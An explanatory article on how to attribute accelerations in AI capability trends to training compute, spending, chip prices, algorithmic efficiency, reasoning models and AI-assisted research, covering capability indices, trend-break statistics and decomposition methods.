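# Attributing changes in the rate of AI progress to spending, algorithms and other causes

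## What is being attributed, and to what

Researchers track the progress of artificial intelligence by giving successive models the same kinds of test and plotting the scores against release dates. The points lie close to a straight line for years at a time, and then the slope changes. Proposed explanations include more money, better algorithms, better data, a new way of training, and AI systems that help to build their successors. Attribution means working out how much each factor contributed to the progress or to a change in its pace.

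Forecasters need to know what is driving AI progress because a trend that depends on spending will end when the money runs out, while one that depends on ideas may continue. The cause also matters for a policy at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided that the doubling plausibly comes from AI's automation of research and not from faster growth in compute or other inputs. A graph showing that the pace doubled would not be enough to establish that the threshold had been met, because it would not show the cause.

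Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, keeps an index of the capability of the best models. Its *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, puts the index's rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. These models learn, through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without reasoning had advanced at 6 points a year. In the same period, budgets grew, training methods changed, developers bought different data, and models began to use far more computing on each answer, so it is hard to tell which of these changes caused the faster advance.

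### The quantities

A capability index is a single score that combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, so that one can compare models of different dates. No one benchmark will do, because early models fail nearly all of a hard one and late models pass nearly all of an easy one. The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and suppose that

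score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50%. They fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so only differences mean anything: GPT-4 as of March 2023 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. (ECI has the same construction but a different unit, and its points do not mix with these.) The fit uses neither dates nor compute. This is a real merit for the purpose of attribution, since a straight line of capability against time is then a finding and not an assumption.

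Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. If a developer can reach with 10²⁴ FLOP what once took 10²⁵, efficiency has risen tenfold. The word "algorithmic" is imprecise, and Epoch AI prefers "software progress" in an essay on the subject, because most estimates of efficiency include the effect of better data, which may well account for the larger part. The same essay defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain, which is the compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old methods.

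A jump changes the level of a trend but not its slope, whereas a trend break is a date at which the slope changes. The two can happen together, as they did with reasoning models according to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), and they are easy to confuse when there are few releases. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump at one model, Mythos, with the same pace before and after, but thinks the scores of unreleased internal models rule this out. The distinction matters for attribution because a single invention can produce a jump, but a lasting trend break needs a cause that keeps producing improvements.

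### The accounting model

The simplest way to connect these quantities is to suppose that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute:

C = k × (ln F + ln A).

Here F is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency relative to some starting date, and k is the number of index units that one gains when effective compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. (One can add a constant to set the zero of the scale, and it drops out of everything below.) The slope of the trend is then

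slope = k × (growth of ln F + growth of ln A),

and an input that multiplies by 4 every year contributes ln 4, or 1.39, to the bracket.

Ho and colleagues write this model as C = k ln F + b, so their b/k corresponds to ln A. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models within a family share data and methods but differ in compute, so the slope of the line through them measures the effect of compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which implies an efficiency gain of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. The overall capability of frontier models rose by 0.55 units a year. On these figures, better methods would have added about 0.3 units a year with compute fixed, and growth in compute added the remaining 0.25 or so.

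By the same numbers, a method that cuts compute needs tenfold produces a one-time jump of 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, which is roughly eight months of ordinary progress. The trend then continues at its previous rate.

The model is imprecise. The three families gave values of k from 0.12 to 0.20, which imply efficiency gains of 1× to 50× a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that some methods save more at larger scale, so k may also vary. But the model is good enough to reveal a mistake in most claims about acceleration.

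The largest contributor to progress is not necessarily the cause of a change in its pace. An input that grows at a constant rate can explain a steady rate of progress but not a change in that rate. Epoch AI reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, and concludes that scale is the dominant factor in AI progress. That may be right, but if compute grew at that rate both before and after September 2024, it added the same number of points each year in both periods, and the extra points came from something else. Attributing an acceleration to compute requires showing that compute itself began to grow faster, or that each multiple of it began to add more points.

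If training compute grows 4× a year and efficiency grows 3×, effective compute grows 12× a year. Compute accounts for ln 4/ln 12, or 56%, of the logarithmic growth, and efficiency for the other 44%. These growth rates are reasonable round figures, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites 4.1× for the compute of notable models, and 3× is a common estimate for efficiency.

Now suppose the slope doubles while k stays fixed. The logarithm of effective compute must then grow twice as fast, which means its annual growth factor is squared, from 12× to 144×. Efficiency growth could rise from 3× to 36× a year while compute growth stays at 4×, or compute growth could rise from 4× to 48× while efficiency growth stays at 3×. Many combinations of the two would also work, and the last row of the table shows one.

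| Compute growth a year | Efficiency growth a year | Effective compute growth a year | Slope, against the old one | Compute's share of the slope | Compute's share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 12× | 1 | 56% | none to share |
| 4× | 36× | 144× | 2 | 28% | 0% |
| 48× | 3× | 144× | 2 | 78% | 100% |
| 6× | 24× | 144× | 2 | 36% | 16% |

On a log scale, going from 3× to 36× means that efficiency improves 3.3 times as fast as before. When efficiency alone doubles the rate of overall progress, its speed-up is always 2 plus the ratio of compute's old contribution to efficiency's. Cotra makes the same calculation with other assumptions and gets 2.5 to 3 times, which corresponds to efficiency having supplied two-thirds to half of the growth before the speed-up.

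Current estimates are too uncertain to rule out a rate of 36× a year, even though it seems absurdly high next to 3×. Epoch AI's best guess for the current pace of software progress is around 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

### Level, slope and change in slope

People who ask how much of AI progress is due to compute may be asking any of three questions, which can have very different answers.

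An attribution may concern the level of progress, meaning how much each cause contributed to the total improvement from an early model to a current one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms for pre-training (the main stage of training, on large amounts of text) had the same effect as using 22,000 times more compute. Compute itself grew about a million-fold over that period. Together, these gains increased effective compute about 22 billion-fold, and compute accounts for 58% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The paper cautions that the 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, because its data contain no observed efficiency gain that large, or even as large as 10,000-fold.

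They may mean the slope, that is, the share of each year's gain. Compute's share is 56% using the round figures above and a little under half using the *Rosetta Stone* figures. If compute grows 5× a year and efficiency anywhere from 2× to 50×, compute's share lies between 70% and 29%, which is too uncertain to quote to the nearest percent.

Or they may mean the change in slope. Compute's share of that change can be zero even when its share of the level and of the slope is large. In the second row of the table, compute provides 56% of the old slope, 28% of the new one and none of the difference. Someone who says that compute drives AI progress and someone who says that compute had nothing to do with the acceleration could both be right about that row.

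The shares add up neatly here only because the model is a sum of logarithms. On most other scales, each factor's contribution depends on how much of the others is already in place, so its share depends on the order in which the factors are added. For example, if compute quadruples and efficiency triples, effective compute measured without logarithms grows from 1 to 12, a gain of 11 points. Compute contributes 3 of those points (27%) if it is added first and 9 (82%) if it is added after efficiency.

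A Shapley decomposition divides an outcome among several causes by averaging each one's contribution over every order of adding them. The method comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. In the example, compute contributes 3 points in one order and 9 in the other, so it gets the average, 6 points of 11, or 55%. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) applied the method to image classifiers and found that compute explained some 30% to 55% of the improvement and that algorithms mattered about as much. Ho and colleagues used it for language models because their equation for prediction error is not linear. They credited 60% to 95% of the gains to scaling up models and data and 5% to 40% to algorithms. Averaging means the result no longer depends on an arbitrary choice of order, but the shares will still be wrong if the underlying equation misstates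 the effect of compute.

### What a causal claim adds

Everything so far is accounting, but to say that a factor caused an acceleration is to make a claim about what would have happened had the factor not changed. The published record doesn't contain that alternative history. Epoch AI points out, for example, that data on existing models cannot show what GPT-4 would have been like with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day, because nobody published such a model. Experiments could fill this gap, but at the frontier they are expensive and developers have little reason to share them.

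Even a well-defined counterfactual leaves a choice about what else to hold constant. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the recent speed-up at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that METR credits AI itself with 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy more research compute (computing for experiments). When Tadepalli counts that expansion separately, AI's share falls below 50%.

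But one could also argue that Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the extra computing without AI assistance, so the effect of that computing is indirectly due to AI. I do not think the data could decide between these two attributions, since each suits a different question. A regulator needs Tadepalli's split to know what a limit on research compute would achieve, while the other is for working out how different the year would have been without AI assistance.

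The usual obstacle to a causal claim is confounding, where something affects both the supposed cause and the outcome and so makes them move together. Investment is an obvious confounder here because the same money buys training compute and pays the researchers who find better methods, so capability would rise alongside compute even if the compute did little. Ho and colleagues list the difficulty of separating the two effects among the limits of their study, since developers have tended to introduce larger models and better algorithms at the same time. The comparison within LLaMA families is one way around this problem. No such family is available for the break of 2024, and Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computing per answer and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other.

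### The candidate causes

Eight possible explanations need testing: spending, cheaper chips, algorithms, data, new training methods, inference compute, AI assistance with research, and measurement error. They enter the accounting model at different places, which determines what would count as evidence for each.

Spending and cheaper chips both affect progress through F. A developer can train with more operations because it pays for more chips or longer runs, or because each dollar buys more operations. Spending or operations per dollar can explain a trend break only if its growth rate rose early enough for the new machines to have trained the models in question. Spending can also affect progress through A, by funding salaries and experiments, which is one reason a budget is a poor guide to how the money contributed.

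Algorithms, data and new training methods all enter the model through A, which nobody observes directly. Analysts measure capability and training compute, estimate k, and call whatever remains efficiency. On its own, then, saying that efficiency growth rose from 3× to 36× mostly restates the acceleration. It becomes an explanation when someone identifies the method or data responsible and shows, preferably by experiment, that it yields a gain of the right size.

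Inference compute, the computing a trained model uses when it answers, has no term of its own. A model that writes ten pages of reasoning may outscore one that writes a line, even though both used the same training compute. The difference then appears in A, as if it came from a better training method.

AI assistance speeds up the search for better methods, so it affects the index in the same way as any other source of better methods. In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointed out that Anthropic's slope roughly doubled in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be a plausible cause. Anthropic may have scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. The index alone cannot separate that explanation from METR's, so an analyst needs evidence on which they differ, such as when each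 company scaled up its reasoning training.

Finally, if the apparent acceleration comes from measurement error, there is less to explain. An index can show faster progress because its makers added benchmarks of a kind that developers had begun to train for, even if other abilities kept improving at the old pace. Three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined accelerated, and those three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML V2 that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of earlier data, so an acceleration might not have shown up.

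## Checking that the rate of progress changed

A steeper line on a chart of AI progress may reflect better models, the tests used, or the way an analyst fitted the line. The acceleration of 2024 still appears in most of the checks researchers have run, but its date is uncertain by more than a year, and its size depends on how far back the series goes.

### Putting different tests on one scale

The ECI is based on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, using only the answers. Examiners can then compare students who took different tests, as long as enough other students took both. Epoch AI applies this method to AI models and 41 benchmarks, using each model's average score on a benchmark instead of its answers to individual questions.

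A small example shows how the scale joins up. If every benchmark has a steepness of 1, the formula of Ho and colleagues rearranges to

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)).

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0. An early model scores 73% on it, so its capability is 1. A later model scores 88%, so its capability is 2. It also scores 50% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2. The newest model is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 88%, so its capability is 4. The newest and early models have no benchmark in common, but they can be compared because the middle model was tested on both benchmarks.

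The full procedure also estimates each benchmark's steepness, and it finds all the numbers at once by minimising the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Errors can pass along the chain. Suppose the hard benchmark really has a steepness of 2. The newest model then belongs at 3 rather than 4, while the other two stay where they were. This kind of mistake stretches the scale only for models recent enough to take the new test, which looks like acceleration on a chart. An analyst can look for it by leaving out one benchmark at a time, refitting, and checking whether the slope changes, since the ranking of the models may hardly change.

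When Epoch AI extended its index back to 2021, the rankings barely changed (the largest move was from 97th place to 102nd), and Epoch took this as reassurance about the trend. That inference is risky because a trend can change substantially even when rankings barely do. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, then drops the benchmarks flagged for contamination (test questions that may have leaked into training data). The new model rankings agreed almost perfectly with the old ones, at 0.998, but the index moved by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a total estimated price decline of 0.73.

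The spacing of points on the index depends on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow an S-curve of the same form. Epoch AI intends the scale to be linear, so that a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but a different curve would compress some parts of the scale and stretch others. This could remove a bend in the trend or create one. Refitting the index with other curves would show how much of the 2024 break depends on this assumption.

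### Fitting a break of unknown date

Once there is a series of scores, the analyst compares a single straight line with a line that changes at some date τ. The general form is

before τ: y = a + b × t

from τ on: y = a + b × t + J + d × (t − τ).

J is the jump in level and d is the change in slope. If J is zero, the line bends without jumping, and if d is zero, it jumps but keeps the same slope. Since the analyst doesn't know the date of the change, τ, beforehand, they try many dates, fit the other parameters for each one, and keep the date with the smallest sum of squared errors (RSS).

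The broken line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because it has more numbers to adjust. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, charges for them:

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + p × ln n,

where n is the number of data points and p the number of fitted parameters. The lower value wins. With 17 points, a bend adds two parameters (d and τ) and must remove at least 28% of the squared error to pay for itself. A bend with a jump adds three and must remove 39%.

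Epoch AI ran this test on the 17 models released up to December 2025 that had scored higher than every model before them. It tried 5,000 dates for a bend without a jump, and 8 April 2024 fitted best. Progress ran at 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. Adding the bend lowered BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, which favours the bend by 5.7 to 1. The published figures imply that the bend removed about 42% of the squared error. When Epoch AI drew 2,000 new samples from the same 17 models, the fit with a bend had the lower BIC in about 80% of them.

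These odds are probably too generous. BIC counts the break date as one ordinary parameter, but a search over thousands of dates gives the line many chances to fit noise. Ho and colleagues measured this problem by testing their own detection method on simulated benchmark scores. The method raises an alarm when the later slope exceeds the earlier one by a set ratio. When the pace of simulated progress doubled at a known date, the method caught the change within two or three months at moderate noise. But it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations of steady progress on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would therefore multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or 2.6.

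Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024 in the actual data, with the slope rising 1.95-fold, from 0.352 to 0.689 of their units a year. That was just short of their twofold threshold. The slopes convert to about 8 and 16 ECI points a year, using the two models that anchor the ECI, which is close to Epoch AI's result. Because the two analyses share a method and much of their data, their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent analyses would be.

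### Why the published estimates differ

METR publishes a different measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Analysts use the logarithm of the time horizon, which has risen in roughly a straight line. Epoch AI applied the same test to this series and found a 40% speed-up in October 2024. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the ECI scores of reasoning models and other models, which produced the rates of 6 and 14 points a year.

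| Measure | Series begins | Form of the fit | Date of the change | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 2019 | One bend, no jump | October 2024 | 1.4× |
| ECI | December 2021 | One bend, no jump | April 2024 | 1.85× |
| ECI | March 2023 | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | September 2024 | 2.2× |

The April date is before the release of the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI's bootstrap, which refits the line to resampled data to see how much the estimate varies, gives a 90% interval of March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. The whole interval is before the release, which seems to rule out reasoning models as the cause.

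The form of the fit probably explains the April date. On 12 September 2024, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models is at 137.3 and its line for other models is at about 132.6. This jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old pace. Extended backwards, the steeper line meets the shallower one in early February 2024. A fit that allows a change in slope but no jump has to place the change near that crossing, months before the first reasoning model existed. The April date is therefore only weak evidence that reasoning models didn't cause the change, and the bootstrap interval doesn't strengthen it, because it also assumes that there was no jump.

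A wrong date may have moved the bend even earlier. The older ECI table lists one Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132. The newer table lists a May version with a score of 127 and a September version with a score of 133. If the 132 belonged to the September version, one of the 17 record-setting models was dated four months too early.

The date of the change is just as uncertain in the time-horizon data, although there is much better evidence that the trend did change. In an independent re-fit, an analyst removed a random fifth of the record-setting models, compared a straight line with a bent one, and repeated this a few thousand times. The bent line scored clearly better on BIC. The middle half of the break dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but the earliest 5% fell at the start of 2023 or before, and nearly all of them came before Epoch AI's October date.

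The size of the speed-up depends on which earlier period is used as the baseline. From DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 to GPT-4 in March 2023, the highest score in Epoch AI's table rose by 22 points in 15 months, or 17 a year. It rose by only 1.5 points in the next 13 months. GPT-4 held the top place for almost a year, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a record. A series that starts in 2023 shows a large acceleration because its baseline is this lull, while one that starts earlier averages the lull with the faster progress before it. On the raw scores, one could even describe 2024 as a return to an earlier pace.

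But the early scores are weak evidence. Only six of the 17 record-setting models came out before the April break, and four of those six predate 2023. Gopher's 90% interval runs from 82 to 110, while o1's covers only four points. Epoch AI advises caution with anything before 2023, but reports that leaving those models out does not substantially change its conclusions. This makes the existence of the break more credible, but its size remains unsettled because the pre-2023 models are the only evidence of a faster period before the lull.

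### Eight curves on four measures

All these fits assume that progress follows one or two straight lines. Epoch AI's most thorough test, the April 2026 study, dropped that assumption and compared how well eight curves predicted models not yet included in the fit.

| Curve | Formula or rule | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump and a new pace |
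| Piecewise line | BIC chooses between no break and one | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration set by p |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | Growth that compounds |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at a finite date |

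The study applied them to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML V2. The researchers built the mathematics index from answers to individual questions in several competitions and benchmarks, including the very hard FrontierMath. For the WeirdML index, they first corrected each score for lucky guesses and for tasks on which a perfect score is unattainable.

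The test, expanding-window cross-validation, mimics forecasting. For the ECI, the researchers fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later models. They then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and measuring the errors again, until the end of the series. They had decided in advance to judge the curves on predictions up to six months ahead. Testing predictions guards against flexible curves better than a penalty does, because a curve that has fitted noise will usually predict badly.

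To see whether one unusual model had decided the result, Epoch AI reran the comparison with each observation dropped in turn or, for the daily versions of the data, with each tenth of the data dropped as a block. It added any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns to a set of best performers. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check, not a formal test.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, a single straight line was outperformed, and separate trends for reasoning models and other models did best overall. Reasoning models began higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single straight line did best on the WeirdML index, but this is weak evidence against the acceleration because the index has so little data from before reasoning models. WeirdML also doesn't allow outside tools, and developers have not focused reinforcement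 learning on coding under such tight limits.

The researchers chose where to divide the models after seeing how the series turned out, which gives the reasoning split an advantage that cross-validation can't remove. Several accelerating curves also did nearly as well on each measure. The results are therefore good grounds for rejecting a constant pace on three measures, but they don't show whether the pace changed once in 2024 or is still accelerating. The forecasts differ greatly, because after a single change the ECI would keep rising by about 14 points a year, whereas on an exponential curve the yearly gain would keep growing.

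### Choices that can create or hide a break

Most analysts fit a trend only to the models that set records, which in Epoch AI's first analysis were 17 of 149. Fitting every model would mix frontier models with small, cheap ones, and a year in which developers released many small models would look like a slowdown. But using only records also introduces a bias. Every score contains some error, and the highest of many scores is likely to have a positive error, so the record tends to rise faster when there are more models. If this bias causes an apparent acceleration, the acceleration should shrink when the analyst follows a fixed line of products instead. Epoch AI ran this check in April 2026 on the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and reached the same conclusions as before.

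Frequent releases cause a related problem. In the 17-point series, six records fall in the 28 months before the break and eleven in the 19 months after it. Ordinary least squares gives every record equal weight, so the later period has more influence on the fit. Frequent releases also reveal progress that would otherwise not show up until the next big model. Epoch AI therefore also fitted daily values interpolated between records. A break that appeared only in the per-release data would have been a product of the release schedule.

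Saturation can hide a real acceleration or create the appearance of one. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a test is most sensitive to capability near its own difficulty. By the formula above, a difference of one percentage point, whether real or due to error, corresponds to about five times as much capability at a score of 95% as at 50%. If faulty questions also keep scores below 100%, strong models bunch together under the ceiling and a real acceleration may not show. When the makers of the index then add harder tests, the models spread out again and progress seems to speed up on that date. An analyst should therefore compare the date of a break with the dates when benchmarks were added to the index.

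Perfect scores are especially awkward because the S-curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability, so the analyst must replace them with a slightly lower score. On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, a score of 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% puts it 6.9 above. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that this choice affects the current version of the index. Rerunning the fit with several replacement scores shows how much of a recent rise depends on the choice.

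Including models that the public cannot use can also change the apparent rate of progress. Three of the early record-setters, Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG, appeared in papers but never became products, while the later ones are products that developers may have tested for months before release. If a developer holds back a strong model for six months, the public record shows a plateau and then a jump, even if internal progress was smooth. Plotting models by the date they finished training would remove this pattern, but developers seldom publish that date.

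Internal data can be hard to compare with public data. Anthropic's version of the index, AECI, covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Because few models link the private benchmarks to the public ones, the newest scores can end up on a stretched scale, as in the example of the three models. AECI points therefore aren't directly comparable with ECI points, and the two shouldn't be joined into one series.

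Coverage is the hardest of these problems to fix. The three measures that accelerated overlap so much in mathematics and programming that their agreement partly counts the same evidence more than once. If only those fields had sped up, their trends would show a break while trends in other fields stayed straight. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* allows part of this check by re-estimating each model's score from the tests in one field, while keeping each benchmark's difficulty and steepness from the general index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, for example, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, a gap equal to about five months of recent progress.

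However, few benchmarks cover other kinds of work over several years, so nobody knows whether progress there also sped up in 2024. The limited evidence suggests that the ECI is a poor guide to such work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

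### The latest readings

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, fitted to records up to June 2026, predicts about 168 for the release date, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174 for the next record-setter. Fable 5.2 is therefore at the top of the interval and six points above the line, which reaches 174 five months later. GPT-6 Astra was also above the line, but well inside the interval. In mid-August the record was two points below the line, and someone who checked only then might have reported a slowdown.

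Some of the six points may come from changes to the index. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. By 23 October, Fable 5.1's score had risen to 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and by November GPT-6 Astra's had risen to 169, although neither model had changed. Epoch AI has also switched the index to a Bayesian model to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The switch shifted the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. If recent scores have generally risen by two or three points since Epoch AI fitted the trend line, Fable 5.2 is only three or four points above it and well inside the interval.

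A fair comparison would use a line refitted to the current scores. Even then, one high score isn't enough to tell a jump from a steeper slope. Fable 5.2 was a jump if the next few record scores rise parallel to the old line but above it, and the pace has changed again if the gap keeps widening.

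## Splitting compute growth into spending, cheaper chips and other parts

Compute is often the first cause that people suggest when progress speeds up, and many treat it as another word for money. But a developer can also raise the compute of a training run by using chips that do more for each dollar, or by keeping the chips busier. An identity connects these quantities:

compute of a run = dollars of chip time × operations per dollar × utilisation.

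The first term is the cost of renting the chips for the length of the run. The second is the number of operations a chip could perform in an hour at peak speed, divided by the price of that hour. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is below one because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) use the same formula in reverse to convert operation counts into dollars.

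The compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, can be split into spending, operations per dollar and utilisation. Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, that the final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour for each chip. If 60,000 chips ran for 120 days at $2 an hour, the run took 173 million chip-hours and cost $346 million. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a dollar buys at most 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. At 35% utilisation, the run comes to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

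Chip time is the number of chips in the developer's fleet, multiplied by the share used for the run and by the length of the run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's fleet at 103,000 H100-equivalents (chips weighted by their speed relative to an H100) at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate, it reached about 200,000 in mid-2024, and GPT-4.5 would have used some 30% of it while training. A developer can therefore move chips from other work to train a larger model without spending more in total.

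### Each part's share of the growth

As with effective compute, each term's share of the growth is the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the logarithm of the total growth factor. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, frontier training compute grows 5× a year and the cost of training grows 3.5×, so spending accounts for ln 3.5/ln 5, or 78%, of the growth in compute.

The other 22% is a factor of 5/3.5, or 1.43 a year, which must come from operations per dollar and utilisation combined. In the 22 models for which Epoch AI had utilisation estimates, utilisation rose about 1.1× a year, which leaves 1.3× for operations per dollar. Spending growth can also be split into longer training runs and a higher hourly cost for the cluster. According to Epoch AI, runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020, so the hourly cost must have grown 2.5× a year.

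| Part | Growth a year | Logarithm | Share of compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer runs | 1.4× | 0.34 | 21% |
| Higher hourly cost of the cluster | 2.5× | 0.92 | 57% |
| Spending (the two rows above) | 3.5× | 1.25 | 78% |
| Operations per dollar | 1.3× | 0.26 | 16% |
| Utilisation | 1.1× | 0.10 | 6% |
| Training compute | 5× | 1.61 | 100% |

The 78% is a rough estimate. The reference page *Epoch AI* gives a 90% interval for compute growth of 4× to 6× a year, which would put spending's share at 90% for the lower rate and 70% for the higher one. An older study by Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016. Combined with compute growth of about 4.2× a year since 2018, that gives a share of 61%. Spending therefore supplied most of the growth in compute, but its share could be from about 60% to 90%.

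The calculation is also partly circular. Analysts who estimate a model's cost from its operation count, as Denain and Wu do, have to assume a price per operation, so dividing compute by cost only recovers that assumption. The 1.3× in the table is more believable because it is close to the 1.35× a year that Epoch AI gets from data on the chips themselves.

Compute growth can also be split by hardware, which gives different shares because it measures different quantities. For models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips grew 1.69× a year, run length 1.53× and speed per chip 1.41×, which makes their shares 41%, 33% and 27%. These rates multiply to 3.6×, less than the measured 4.2×, because many models lack one of the three figures. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which uses data on more than 500 systems, also concludes that the growth came mainly from larger clusters. Faster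 chips don't necessarily provide more operations per dollar. If a new chip is 41% faster and costs 41% more, operations per dollar stay the same, and the whole gain comes from spending.

Averages over several years also hide uneven growth. Epoch AI reports that chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49× a year since 2023, but it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Developers who rent chips may not have benefited, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the price of a chip-hour rose about 30% in 2026. A dollar spent renting the same chip therefore bought about 23% fewer operations.

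### Why training runs outgrew the supply of chips

The computing capacity of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5× a year, half the rate for frontier training compute. The two rates cover different years, which one should account for before looking for other causes of the gap. The 5× is an average since 2020, while the 2.5× begins in 2024 and follows a year in which sales of capacity grew about 6×. *Epoch AI* also reports signs of a further slowdown since then, but says they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

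Chip sales don't directly measure the compute available for training, because a training run can use any chip in operation, not only those sold in the latest quarter. After a surge in sales like that of 2023, the stock of chips keeps growing faster than sales for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, while newly installed capacity grew 2.7×.

A fairer comparison uses the stock of Nvidia chips, whose total computing power Epoch AI estimates has grown about 2.3× a year since 2019. This excludes Google's own chips, which Google uses to train its models. That leaves a gap of 5/2.3, or 2.2× a year. Longer runs account for 1.4× of the gap and better utilisation for 1.1×. The remaining 1.4× must have come from using a larger share of the world's chips on a single run, or from switching to less precise numbers, which chips process faster. Concentration played a part,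 since OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled.

Neither longer runs nor concentration can go on for ever. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. If it starts later, it can use better chips and methods, but it has less time to train. With improvement by a factor of e^g a year, a run of T years achieves effective compute proportional to

T × e^(−gT),

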